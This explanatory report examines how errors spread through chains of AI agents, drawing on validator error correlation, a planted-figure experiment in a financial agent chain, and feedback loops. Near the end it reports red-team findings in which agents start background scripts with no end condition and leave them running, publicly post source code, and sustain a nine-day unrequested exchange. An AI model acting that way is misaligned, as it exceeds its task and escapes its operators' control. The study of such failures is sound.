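In August 2026, Elastic published an accuracy figure for a related set of three agents used by its security team. At first, the agents' verdicts agreed with analysts' only about 60 per cent of the time, and analysts stopped reading the summaries because checking them took longer than doing the work themselves. Elastic then gave the agents more context, including instructions written for each detection rule, information about high-risk employees, and the results of similar cases from the past 30 days. Agreement rose to 92 per cent without a change of model.

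This is a large improvement, and the explanation is plausible. But overall agreement is a poor measure of how many attacks the agents miss, because real attacks are rare. To show why past cases are useful, Elastic describes a rule that has fired 50 times, with 48 false alarms. A program that always answered "false alarm" would be right 96 per cent of the time on that rule and would miss both attacks. Elastic would need to report the agents' results on real attacks separately. The agreement figure also covers only cases where an analyst recorded a reason for closing them, so it cannot include alerts that a chain closes before any analyst sees them.

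Errors in this measurement may also affect later verdicts. Analysts can now click a button labelled "Close Case: AI Correct", which fills in the notes and closes the case. If an analyst clicks it on a wrong verdict, the case counts as correct. The agents' instructions tell them to treat analysts' past decisions as the truth, so they can use the mistake as evidence when the same rule fires again. How often this happens depends on how carefully people check verdicts before approving them, which researchers have studied in other settings.

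### How much a second agent catches

Salem calls the validator "the gate" and reports that it catches overconfident plans, but he gives no error rates. The protection it provides depends on how many of the triage agent's mistakes it detects.

Suppose the triage agent gets 10 plans out of 100 wrong, and the validator misses 20 per cent of those errors. Two wrong plans get through:

0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02

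Now suppose both agents see the same incomplete evidence and tend to misread it in the same way, so the validator misses 60 per cent of the errors:

0.10 × 0.60 = 0.06

Six wrong plans get through. The validator is still useful, because without it ten would. But an operator who had measured a 20 per cent miss rate on errors from another source would expect two.

Agents with separate jobs may still rely on the same evidence. LaunchDarkly's validator goes back to the original alert, which is better than reading only the plan, but a log missing for one agent is probably missing for both. In Elastic's chain, all later agents read the same background note instead of repeating the queries. If the company's records list a laptop under the wrong owner, every stage works with the wrong owner, and the Final Review agent cannot look it up elsewhere. Elastic keeps the specialised agents from biasing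 the reviewer with verdicts, but the reviewer still sees the Initial Triage agent's verdict in the case file.

A validator can also reject good plans. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automatic checking, finds that language models used as checkers tend to accept too much. In one test on mathematics problems, a model accepted 33.6 per cent of wrong answers and rejected 16.2 per cent of right ones. At those rates, the validator would let through about three of the 10 wrong plans and reject about 15 of the 90 good ones. More than two-thirds of its rejections would be mistaken, and each one would take up an engineer's time. The tendency varies between models, and another in the same review accepted only 2 per cent of wrong answers but rejected 39.2 per cent of right ones.

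### How often different models make the same mistake

One way to try to avoid shared blind spots is to use a different model for each stage. Researchers have measured how well this works, mostly with exam questions and similar tasks. These tasks differ from investigating an alert, but they have known answers, so researchers can count shared errors.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models and counted how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly. Shared wrong answers are the dangerous case for a validator, because one that had reached a different wrong answer would at least flag the disagreement. On one set of questions, pairs of models chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they picked among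 the wrong options at random. On another set, the figures were 42 per cent and about 13 per cent.

Models from the same company agreed more often in their errors, but only by about 2 percentage points on the first set of questions. Accuracy had a larger effect. The more accurate two models were, the more their remaining errors coincided, even if they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues also tested models as judges, counting an answer as correct if it matched the judge's own. The judges overestimated models weaker than themselves because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own.

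*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a later test in a specialised field, found even more overlap. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3 per cent. The best single model was right on 90.5 per cent, so an operator who replaced it with the vote would have paid for 14 more models and got worse answers.

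Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how much independent information such a group provides. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. Kohli used the majority answer of 100 people as the correct one. The correlation between two models' errors was 0.39 on average, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that the models always fail together. The number of independent votes follows from this formula, in which *k* is the number of models and *φ* the average correlation:

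*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *φ*) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

Nine models therefore provided about as much information as two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such item. When the models were unanimous, they were right about 91 per cent of the time. Many of the sentences were ambiguous even to people, so the models might have done better on clearer questions. But Kohli found that shared difficulty explained only a small part of the result. A different task, in which models chose the better of two answers, gave a similar number of independent votes.

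The correlation also makes it possible to estimate a validator's miss rate. If two models each err with probability *p*, and their errors have correlation *φ*, then the chance that one errs when the other has erred is *p* + *φ*(1 − *p*). With an error rate of 10 per cent and Kohli's correlation, this gives:

0.10 + 0.39 × 0.90 ≈ 0.45

If the two agents' errors were independent, a validator that is right 90 per cent of the time would miss 10 per cent of the triage agent's errors. With correlated errors it might miss up to 45 per cent, and four or five wrong plans in 100 would get through instead of one. This estimate assumes that the correlation found on Kohli's sentences also holds for repair plans, which nobody seems to have measured. It is also a maximum, because the two agents may be wrong about the same plan in different ways, and the validator would then object.

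The correlation is even higher in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of three models from different companies on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. It cites typical values between 0.1 and 0.3 for human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable, because an event that surprises everyone pushes all the forecasts wrong in the same direction. This affects people too, so the gap between people and models is more informative than the 0.77 alone.

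### Choosing a better validator

Checking with a different model can reduce shared errors, though it does not remove them. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on both solving problems and checking solutions. Models were more likely to accept wrong solutions that came from themselves or their own model family. Checking by a model from another family helped most, and it helped more when the two models' solutions were less alike. The tests used openly available models that are smaller and older than the best current ones.

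Lu and colleagues also found that strong reasoning models gained very little from checking their own solutions in a separate step. One likely reason is that they already check their work while solving the problem, as Qwen3 models did in 96 per cent of their answers. LaunchDarkly uses a heavier reasoning model for both triage and validation, because mistakes there have serious consequences, and a cheaper model for carrying out the plan. If triage and validation use the same model, using a different model for one of them might improve the chain more than longer instructions would.

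In the same tests, the benefit of checking also depended on the task. Checking helped most with mathematics and logic puzzles. A finished Sudoku, for example, is hard to produce but easy to check. Checking helped least with questions that depend on factual knowledge, since the checker needs to know the same facts as the solver. Deciding whether an unusual login is an attack is probably closer to a factual question, so a second opinion may add little unless the second agent also gets new evidence. A code change is easier to check, because a program can run tests on it. The benefit of such checks also depends on where in the chain they happen.

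LaunchDarkly could estimate its validator's miss rate from tickets it already has. If, for example, the validator rejects 12 wrong plans and the on-call engineers find 18 more among those it approved, it missed 18 of 30, or 60 per cent. The true rate would be higher if the engineers also overlooked some. This test uses the triage agent's real mistakes and would show whether the validator catches most of them or only those its own model would not have made.

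## An experiment on how a wrong figure passes through four agents

Even a good validator can fail if it comes too late in a chain. By then other agents have built on the error, and the material that would expose it may be gone. Singh and Pawar (2026) tested this by planting wrong numbers in a chain of four agents and counting how many reached the final report. They presented the paper, *The Hallucination Snowball*, at a workshop of ICML, a machine-learning conference.

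The chain writes financial analyses. A researcher agent takes exact figures from American companies' regulatory filings. An analyst agent calculates changes and ratios from the researcher's text. A writer agent turns the analysis into a narrative of 300 to 500 words, and a reviewer agent checks the narrative for internal consistency. Each agent after the first receives only the previous agent's text, so the reviewer never sees the filings. One program calls the four agents in a fixed order, but the handoffs work as they would if the agents triggered one another.

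The assignments came from FinanceBench, a set of 150 questions about company filings with answers checked by experts. Singh and Pawar dropped ten questions that produced no numbers to alter and rewrote the other 140 as longer assignments. After the researcher agent finished each assignment, a program altered two or three numbers in its text, for a total of 346 alterations. The program raised or lowered dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15 to 40 per cent, and percentages by 3 to 12 points. Singh and Pawar call these errors hallucinations, though the word usually means false statements produced by a language model, and here an ordinary program produced them. Singh and Pawar had a record of every alteration, so they could look for it at each later stage.

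### From a cost figure to an approved conclusion

Singh and Pawar illustrate the process with Boeing's cost of goods sold, the amount the company spends to make what it sells. The true figure is $63.1 billion, but the researcher's text gives $71.2 billion. At this point, anyone with the filing can find the mistake by comparing the two numbers.

The analyst agent then reports that costs rose 8.3 per cent in a year. To check this, a reader has to find both years' costs and repeat the calculation. The error may also have turned a fall in costs into a rise. If $71.2 billion is 8.3 per cent more than the year before, the earlier cost was about $65.7 billion, and the true figure is 4 per cent less than that.

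The writer agent reports that Boeing faced "significant cost headwinds" and blames supply chain disruptions. It is now explaining an increase that, on these numbers, never happened. Anyone who corrects the cost at this stage must also notice that the percentage and the explanation need to be removed. The reviewer agent approves the analysis as well structured and soundly reasoned. The analysis is internally consistent, and the reviewer has nothing else to compare it with.

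The Boeing figures are only an illustration. Their error of 12.8 per cent is slightly smaller than the ones in the experiment.

### How many errors the checkers found at each stage

In the first experiment, the four agents ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from OpenAI. Two checkers read the output of every stage without changing it. One was the larger model GPT-4o, told to act as a forensic auditor. It had no access to the filings and could flag only what looked suspicious. The other was a program that used no language model and compared the numbers with the known answers, the evidence from the filings and the researcher's unaltered text.

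| Output checked | Errors GPT-4o found | Errors the number-matching program found | Errors at least one of them found |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Both checkers lost the most ground at the first handoff, where plain figures became calculations. The reviewer agent made little difference.

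In the final reports, both checkers missed 82 of the 346 errors (23.7 per cent). Singh and Pawar conclude that the chain made these errors invisible, because every error was detectable at the first stage. Their table contradicts the claim about the first stage, where both checkers missed about eight errors that were detected only later. Even so, the general pattern of errors becoming harder to detect along the chain still holds.

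A simpler explanation for part of the decline may be that the writer agent left out some of the false figures, so the checker could not flag them. In a later experiment with a different model, Singh and Pawar found that about 39 per cent of the false figures had disappeared from the final report without any check. If the first chain also dropped many figures, some of the 82 undetected errors were harmless because they were no longer in the report.

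Singh and Pawar also tested whether a better model could find the errors while they were still plain numbers. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 each found between 72 and 76 per cent of them. Llama 3 70B found 51.4 per cent, and Qwen3.5, the best of the five, found 87.0 per cent. Singh and Pawar give separate results by type of error for every model except GPT-4o. These four models did better on altered percentages (71 to 98 per cent) than on altered dollar amounts (49 to 86 per cent). A profit margin that is 12 points too high often looks absurd, but a large company's costs can be overstated by 15 per cent and still look plausible.

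Singh and Pawar call this a structural ceiling, because no amount of reasoning can distinguish a plausible wrong cost from the right one. The argument is convincing for a private figure that was not in the model's training data, but weaker for Boeing, because a newer model may have memorised its published accounts. They also estimate that Qwen3.5 would find only 60 to 65 per cent of the errors in the final report, but they calculated this from the rates at which detection had fallen and did not test it.

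### The same check at the end and at every handoff

In the main experiment, Singh and Pawar ran three versions of the chain on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first had no check. In the second, a number-matching program checked the reviewer's finished text. In the third, the same program acted as a gate at each of the three handoffs. When a gate found a wrong number, it added an instruction for the next agent to use the corrected figure.

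| | No check | Check at the end | Gate at every handoff |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| False figures in the final report, out of 346 | 210 (60.7%) | 202 (58.4%) | 56 (16.2%) |
| Reports free of false figures, out of 140 | 26 (18.6%) | 28 (20.0%) | 96 (68.6%) |
| Errors counted as corrected | 26.6% | 26.3% | 54.0% |
| Quality score, from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The gates removed most of the false figures, and the difference is far too large to be due to chance. They added only about 0.9 seconds in total to a chain in which each agent takes three to five seconds.

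The check at the end could report errors but not correct them, because it ran after the last agent and the chain had no way to send a report back to an earlier one. Since the check did not change the text, the difference between 210 and 202 false figures must come from ordinary variation between runs.

The two versions differ in their power to correct errors as well as in the placement of the check, although Singh and Pawar write that the comparison isolates placement. A fairer comparison would have used a final check that returns a faulty report to the agent that can repair it. Early checking would probably still have an advantage, because in the first experiment the number-matching program found 91.9 per cent of the errors in the researcher's text and only 67.1 per cent in the reviewer's. But this experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement from 58.4 to 16.2 per cent came from checking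 earlier.

Other evidence suggests that the power to correct errors matters a great deal. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that splits each message between agents into single claims, compares them with claims it has already confirmed, and sends contradictions back to the agent that wrote them. In tests with planted falsehoods, the complete defence kept them out of the final product in 89 to 94 per cent of runs on average, depending on how strictly it checked. When the researchers removed the blocking but kept the checks, only 3.1 per cent of runs ended without the falsehood, compared with 2.2 per cent with no defence. The checks still used nearly five times as many tokens as the undefended system, so a gate that only logs errors may add expense while giving almost no protection.

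### Why the gated reports scored lower

The gates lowered the quality score to 3.93, from 4.44 with the check at the end. Singh and Pawar reviewed the 266 errors that the gates had flagged and found only one case in which a gate had rejected a correct number. In 87 cases, however, the next agent removed the false figure but didn't replace it with the right one, which left a gap in the report.

The score measures only whether a report is internally consistent. A fluent report about Boeing's rising costs can therefore score higher than one that leaves out the cost because the figure was wrong. An operator who used this score to compare the two versions would pick the chain with more than three times as many false figures.

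The gated reports scored 0.23 points lower than the reports with no check, but variation between runs could account for a gap that large. The reports with a check at the end scored 0.28 points higher than those with no check, even though the check changed nothing in them. The missing numbers are still a real defect.

Singh and Pawar expect better results from putting the correct value directly into the next agent's context. A gate that has the exact value could also replace the wrong number before the handoff, so the correction wouldn't depend on the next agent following a note.

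### Three gates that miss the same errors

The paper offers a formula that uses the share of errors each gate fails to flag to predict how many errors survive in a chain of any length. The table adds the number of false figures that remained in the text each gate read, calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Gate after | Flagged, out of 346 | Not flagged | False figures still in the text |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
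| Researcher | 261 (75.4%) | 24.6% | 335 |
| Analyst | 179 (51.7%) | 48.3% | 243 |
| Writer | 37 (10.7%) | 89.3% | 85 |

Singh and Pawar treat the "not flagged" column as the probability that an error escapes each gate. For a chain of *n* agents, they multiply these probabilities:

P(survival) = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ₋₁

For the four agents, this gives:

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 0.106

The formula predicts that 10.6 per cent of the errors survive, or about 37 out of 346. In the experiment, 56 survived, or 16.2 per cent. Singh and Pawar attribute the difference to numbers that the gates failed to recognise because an agent had rounded them or changed the units.

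As in the film studio, multiplying is correct only if the failures are independent, and here they are not. The first gate flagged 261 errors and missed 85. The other two gates found only five of those 85, but would have found about 48 if their misses had been independent of the first gate's. Together, the three gates flagged 266 errors, or 76.9 per cent. The remaining 80 errors, or 23.1 per cent, passed all three gates, more than twice the predicted share.

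This is probably because all three gates use the same program and reference data. If the program cannot match "71200" with "$71.2B" after the first agent, it will probably fail again after the second. Three gates therefore caught barely more errors than one would have.

It may seem odd that 80 errors passed every gate but only 56 reached the final report. The explanation is that agents drop numbers for their own reasons. With no check at all, the share of false figures present in the text fell from 96.8 per cent after the researcher to 92.2, 65.9 and finally 60.7 per cent. If the 80 missed errors dropped out at the usual rate, about 49 of them would remain:

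80 × 0.607 ≈ 49

The other seven or so would then be errors that a gate had flagged and an agent repeated anyway. This rough estimate comes closer to 56 than the formula does. The formula underestimates how many errors pass the gates and leaves out the ones that disappear by themselves, and these two mistakes partly cancel out. The formula would predict that every error survives in a chain without gates.

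The figure of 89.3 per cent for the last gate is the share of all 346 errors that it did not flag. Most of those errors had already gone by then, so the figure doesn't prove Singh and Pawar's claim that errors become almost impossible to find once they are part of a narrative. If the 37 errors flagged by the last gate were among the 85 false figures still in the text, it found about 44 per cent of them. By the same calculation, the first gate found 78 per cent and the second 74 per cent. Detection got worse, mainly at the last gate, but the decline was much less steep than in the formula's probabilities.

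### Where to put a gate

Singh and Pawar advise operators to put the first gate directly after the first agent and the second gate after the second agent. They consider the third gate a waste of money if resources are short. In their data, the first gate flagged nearly every error that any gate flagged.

However, flagging an error did not always remove it. After the first gate, the analyst's text still contained 243 false figures. The gate had missed at most 85 of these, so at least 158 had come with a warning, though the analyst may have mentioned some of them only to reject them. The share of false figures in the text fell most after the second gate, from 70.2 to 24.6 per cent. The writer agent would have dropped some of these false figures without a gate, but probably fewer than a third.

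Singh and Pawar did not run the chain with only the first gate, so nobody knows how many errors would have survived. The second gate found almost nothing new, but it may have helped by repeating a warning. It would be sensible for an operator to test the chain with and without the later gates before removing them to save money.

The advice also depends on where the errors began. The experiment put every error into the researcher's text, so the first gate, placed after the researcher, could have caught all of them. In a working chain, the analyst agent may also divide the wrong way round, or the writer agent may invent a cause, and the first gate would catch neither. An operator needs to know where errors arise before deciding which handoff to guard.

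### What the gates knew

The gates had reference values to check against, which a live chain may lack. If an operator already had a complete list of correct figures, the researcher agent would be unnecessary. A more realistic gate would keep the original filing and check each extracted number against it. This could work for a cost that appears in the filing, but less well for the claim that supply chain disruptions caused an increase.

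Moving a check earlier does not help if it compares against the wrong thing. Mishra (2026), in *Cascading Hallucination in Agentic RAG*, studies systems that retrieve documents and then reason about them in several steps. A checker that compares each step only with the step before it will approve an error that follows correctly from a false premise. The increase of 8.3 per cent, for instance, may be calculated correctly from the wrong cost. This is almost true by definition, since Mishra counts an error as cascading only if it is consistent with the text it came from, but many checks do have this weakness.

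Mishra's own system compares later steps with the documents retrieved at the start and with a summary of the top three documents, in case the first one is wrong. Mishra reports that the system reduced the spread of errors by 82.1 per cent, compared with 18.5 per cent for checkers that read only the final output. These results come from the system's designer, who also made the cases for one of the four test sets.

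A simpler protection would be for the researcher agent to hand over each number in a labelled field with the page of the filing it came from, and for the later agents to pass that reference on. Singh and Pawar mention such structured handoffs as an alternative they did not test. The handoffs might remove much of the need for gates.

Other limits make it hard to apply the exact rates to other systems. The planted errors were large, and the gates would pass small errors because they accepted any number within 2 per cent of the reference. The agents ran on small, older models, and newer ones might query a suspicious figure more often or follow the correction notes more reliably. Numbers are also unusually easy to check, whereas a contract summary can mislead without containing anything that a program could mark as wrong.

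### How an error spreads through other arrangements

In a straight chain, an error has only one path. Xie and colleagues tracked one false statement through six common frameworks for building multi-agent systems. Two of these pass work along a chain, two have a central agent that directs the others, and two let all the agents read one another's messages. Xie and colleagues put the statement, a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved, into the first agent's basic instructions and counted how many agents repeated it or relied on it. They did not count agents that mentioned the notice to reject it.

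In five of the six frameworks, every agent came to rely on the false notice, even though some of these systems included an agent assigned to review the work or test its quality. In chains, the notice passed from one agent to the next, while in systems with a central agent, that agent spread it to all the others almost at once. The test was severe because language models are trained to obey their basic instructions. An agent might be less likely to accept an error it finds in an ordinary document.

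Xie and colleagues describe the spread with a formula borrowed from models of contagion. Suppose an agent reads messages from several others that have already accepted a false claim, and each message convinces it with probability *β*. If *m* is the number of such messages, the chance that at least one convinces it is:

1 − (1 − *β*)ᵐ

Fitting a fuller version of this model to the data gave a *β* of about 0.92 for agents arranged in layers, as in a chain, and 0.37 for agents that all read one another. A single message was therefore usually enough in a chain. When the agents all read one another, each message was much less convincing, but three together would still succeed about 75 per cent of the time, because 1 − 0.63³ ≈ 0.75.

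The model also implies a warning rule, which is that a small error should grow if *β* × *ρ* is greater than the rate at which agents drop false claims, where *ρ* measures how strongly messages circulate among the agents. This rule would be of little use to the operator of a one-way chain. No message in such a chain comes back to an agent that has already read it, so *ρ* is zero and the rule would give no warning even if every agent passed the error on.

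Where an error enters can matter more than the error itself. When Xie and colleagues gave a false statement to the central agent in the two frameworks that have one, it reached all the other agents. When they gave it to an outer agent instead, it reached only 9.7 per cent of the agents in one framework and 15.9 per cent in the other. This supports placing the strictest gate in front of a stage that many others read from. In Elastic's chain, that would be the background note every agent uses.

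Xie and colleagues also tested how timing affects correction. On average, an intervention at the second step came after 1.0 rounds of contaminated work, one at the fourth step after 2.9, and one at the sixth after 3.9. Later corrections therefore have more to undo, but this result was almost inevitable because the measure counts the contaminated work produced before the intervention. It does not show whether the agents accepted late corrections less readily.

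### When one agent does better than several

An operator can avoid handoffs by giving the whole task to one agent. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a single agent with four arrangements of several agents on six sets of tasks, including web research, office work and programming. (A different Kim and colleagues counted shared errors between models.) They tested 260 combinations, using nine models from three companies. Every arrangement had the same tools and the same overall limit on reasoning.

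On average, adding agents made almost no difference to success. The average hides large effects in both directions:

| Task | One agent | Several agents, worst to best arrangement |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Financial research | 34.9% | about 55% to 63.1% |
| Crafting objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 17.0% to 34.6% |
| Repairing real software | 52.2% | 44.4% to 51.1% |

The financial questions divide well because one agent can read the news, another the company's filings and a third the reports on its operations, without waiting for each other's conclusions. A coordinating agent then combines their findings. Singh and Pawar's chain also analyses companies, but its analyst can only work with what the researcher hands over.

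In the Minecraft tasks, each action depends on the one before. To make a wall from a stone called diorite, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone onto the crafting grid and made the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. Looking up the recipe takes one step and every agent can see the inventory, so only the third agent was necessary, and the other two used up the budget on messages.

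Kim and colleagues also measured how errors spread. They report that errors were amplified 17.2 times when several agents worked separately and a program simply joined their answers, compared with 4.4 times when a coordinating agent checked the answers first. This measure estimates how much extra work the agents' failures to coordinate caused. It does not count wrong answers, which could not have increased 17 times because a single agent already failed on 53 per cent of the tasks. By their other measure, which counts failed tasks, the increase was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times. The amplification figure also did not predict success once they took other properties of the system into account.

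Factual errors fell by 22.7 per cent on average in arrangements where a coordinator or other agents checked the results. They fell by 31.4 per cent on the financial questions, where a checker can compare exact numbers. Errors rose by 4.6 per cent where no agent compared the results.

The most reliable finding is that additional agents brought little benefit or did harm once a single agent solved more than about 45 per cent of the tasks. As models improve, teams will therefore be worthwhile for fewer tasks. Kim and colleagues also tried three newer models, but only on web research. Single agents using these models solved between 34 and 45 per cent of the tasks, and the best arrangement of several agents solved 48 to 50 per cent. That comparison favours the teams somewhat, because the best of four arrangements was chosen after the results were known.

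This study did not test a straight chain, so it does not show how much a chain loses by dividing a task. The equal budgets also put the teams at a disadvantage, because each agent had less room to reason than the single agent did. In a chain of triggered agents, each stage normally has its own budget, which costs the operator more but may reduce the losses. Still, if one agent can do the whole job, the operator should measure how often it succeeds alone before adding a handoff.

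## Two programs that watched each other's prices

The chains so far have run in one direction. A false figure from Singh and Pawar's researcher agent could pass through at most three more agents, because the reviewer's report triggered nothing. If a late stage's output triggers an earlier stage, the chain becomes a loop, and the same mistake can pass through it many times. A well-known example from 2011 involved two pricing programs, each following one simple rule and neither using a language model.

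That spring, a researcher in the laboratory of Michael Eisen, an evolutionary biologist, wanted to buy *The Making of a Fly*, a classic book on developmental biology by Peter Lawrence that was out of print. Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper of which cost $1,730,045.91. Eisen thought at first that this was a joke, but both sellers of the new copies were well established, with thousands of customer ratings. He then tracked their prices daily, as he describes in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011).

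Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of the other seller, bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook raised its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Each price change triggered the other seller's program.

Each rule makes sense on its own. profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than its competitor. bordeebook's rule is harder to explain, because a higher price seems to guarantee that nobody will buy from it. Eisen suspects that bordeebook did not own the book and was relying on its better ratings to attract a buyer. It would then have had to buy a copy elsewhere to fill the order, so it needed a margin.

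Together, the two rules multiply the price in every round:

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684

At that rate, the price rises almost 11-fold in ten rounds, since 1.2684¹⁰ ≈ 10.8. Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook* gives $2,198,177.95 as the first price of the more expensive copy. Ten rounds would raise that to about $23,698,700, which is very close to the peak Eisen saw on 18 April, $23,698,655.93 plus $3.99 shipping. He had been watching since 8 April, according to January Magazine's *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011), which quotes CNN, so the ten rounds took ten days.

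On 19 April, profnath's price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon fell to $134.97. That was again 1.27059 times profnath's price, so bordeebook's program was apparently still applying its old rule. Somebody at profnath had presumably noticed the loop, and changing one of the two rules was enough to break it. When Adweek looked later, profnath had no copy left and bordeebook was asking $976.98.

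Nobody has established when the loop began. If it started at about $135 and ran one round a day, it would have taken 41 rounds, or almost six weeks, to reach the price that Eisen's colleague found.

Eisen points out that neither program had a sanity check on the prices it produced. Every step would have passed a check that compared each new price with the competitor's, because the two prices were always related exactly as intended. Mishra described the same weakness in step-by-step checkers. A fixed ceiling of $500, however, would have stopped the rise from $135 in the sixth round.

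The price rose only because the product of the two factors was greater than 1. If both sellers try to be the cheapest, the product is less than 1 and the price falls. In *Automated Pricing Tool*, a thread on Amazon's forum for sellers, Seller_4MlYJvoHfdkDh asks whether two programs that each undercut the other by a penny would keep doing so every 15 minutes. Another seller says they would, until one of them reaches its minimum price. The sellers had set a minimum because they could imagine losing money on a sale, whereas a price that is far too high causes no obvious loss.

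### When each event causes further events

In the booksellers' loop, each price change caused exactly one other change, and only the prices grew. In other loops, the number of events can grow as well.

Suppose the film studio has agent C announce every finished film in the producer's chat, and puts agent C on agent A's list of permitted senders. Agent A sometimes mistakes an announcement for a request and renders the film again. An idempotency key doesn't prevent this, because each announcement is a new message with its own ID.

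If agent A makes this mistake with probability *m*, the film that the producer wanted leads to *m* unwanted films on average. Those lead to *m* × *m* more, and so on. The expected total, including the first film, is:

1 + *m* + *m*² + *m*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *m*)

With *m* at 0.5, the studio renders an average of two films for each request. With *m* at 0.9 it renders ten, which takes more than six hours at 38 minutes each. The total rises steeply as *m* approaches 1, and at 1 it has no limit. If a slightly different prompt or a new model moved *m* from 0.9 to 0.95, the average would double to 20 films and the bill would double too. At 0.99, the average would be 100 films.

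The same formula applies if one event can cause several others, where *m* is the average number it causes. Suppose agent C announces each film in two chats, and agent A mistakes each announcement for a request with probability 0.6. Then *m* is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, so the expected number of films grows by 20 per cent each round.

Even this loop can end by itself, because agent A may happen to ignore both announcements before there are many films. To find the probability *q* that this happens, consider what each announcement does. With probability 0.4 agent A ignores it, and with probability 0.6 it starts a new film, whose own loop ends with probability *q*. Both announcements must lead nowhere in the end, so:

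*q* = (0.4 + 0.6*q*)²

The smaller solution, 4/9, is the probability that the chain stops, or about 44 per cent. An operator who tries the chain once therefore has an almost even chance of seeing it stop, and may conclude that it is safe. A more reliable check is to list what each stage writes and watches, and look for any output that leads back to an earlier trigger.

Email engineers knew this kind of growth well. *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail* (Moore, 2004), the internet standard RFC 3834, sets out rules for programs that answer messages automatically. It mentions occasional mail loops and a worse fault called "sorcerer's apprentice" mode, in which one incoming message causes several outgoing ones, each of which triggers the same fault again. In this mode, the formula's *m* is greater than 1.

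The calculation assumes that *m* stays the same from round to round. With language models, *m* may change, because an agent could notice that a conversation is repeating itself and stop. Whether agents do this has to be tested.

### Two agents that kept talking for nine days

For *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues set up six agents with OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal assistants. The agents had email accounts, access to Discord and permission to run commands on their own virtual machines. For two weeks, twenty researchers tried to make them fail.

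A false alarm prompted the experiment on loops. Two agents appeared to be answering each other endlessly, and their owner panicked and shut one down. In fact, a user had been stepping in every few messages to make them write more. Without a trace of what triggered each message, the owner could not easily tell a loop from a conversation that a person kept going.

The researchers then tried to create a real loop between two of the agents, Ash and Flux, both running on the model Kimi K2.5. They made four attempts, using requests from someone who owned neither agent.

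In the first, the user asked Ash to keep checking its files until nothing had changed. Ash found one changed file, waited about three minutes, declared the files stable and stopped.

The second request was designed to trap Ash in a loop. Ash was to write the time of its last check into a file and also watch that file, so each check would change the file. Ash did not loop itself, but it started two background scripts, one to update the file and one to monitor it, and reported "Setup Complete!" Neither script had an end condition. When the user asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly listed the problems, including wasted resources and the difficulty of stopping the scripts later. But it left both scripts running and offered to build a version that could handle more files.

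On the third attempt, the user asked Ash to compare notes with Flux on Discord. Flux saw its own earlier messages, tagged with its own user ID, and concluded that a second copy of itself had written them. It began posting its source code publicly so that the supposed copy could compare. Ash described the mistake accurately but did not intervene. After about six minutes, Flux realized its mistake and ended the exchange.

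On the fourth attempt, the user told both agents to answer each other's messages, each time with a comment and a new question. The exchange lasted at least nine days and had used about 60,000 tokens by the time the researchers wrote the paper. The two agents designed a coordination protocol that nobody had asked for. Flux also set up a scheduled job to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash.

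This loop followed from the instruction, which required one reply to every message and so set *m* to 1. But neither agent ended it, and the messages would probably have looked like useful work to anyone who read a few of them. The agent finished cleanly in only one attempt, which was also the only one where the request said when to stop. One trial of each kind, with one model, is too little to estimate a failure rate. Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures can occur, not to measure how often they do.

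Another of their cases suggests why an agent should not be responsible for stopping its own loop. Under pressure from an angry researcher, Ash announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but each new message addressed to it triggered it again, and it answered. Ash could not filter incoming messages or switch off its own trigger. A stopping mechanism has to run in the watcher or in the service that delivers the events, before the model reads anything.

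### Ignoring automatic messages

The simplest safeguard is for each agent to ignore events it produced itself. A program can check this by comparing the sender's ID with the agent's own. Flux got this comparison wrong when the decision was left to the model. The check prevents an agent from answering itself, but it doesn't stop two agents from triggering each other. bordeebook's program never reacted to its own price, and Ash and Flux each answered the other, so the check would not have stopped either of these loops.

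Email has a broader version of this brake. Under the 2004 standard, quoted in Dovetail Software's *Avoid Mickey Mouse Email Loops* (2009), an automatic responder "MUST NOT blindly send a response for every message received". More usefully, responders are supposed to add a line named "Auto-Submitted" to the hidden header of each reply, which marks it as the work of a program so that other responders can ignore it, whoever sent it. This prevents loops even between two programs whose owners have never heard of each other, as long as at least one adds the label and the other heeds it.

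A chain of agents cannot adopt this rule unchanged, because its agents have to respond to other programs. The operator can still use the label to specify which automatic senders may trigger which stage. For example, agent A could accept requests from people and ignore everything that agent C posts.

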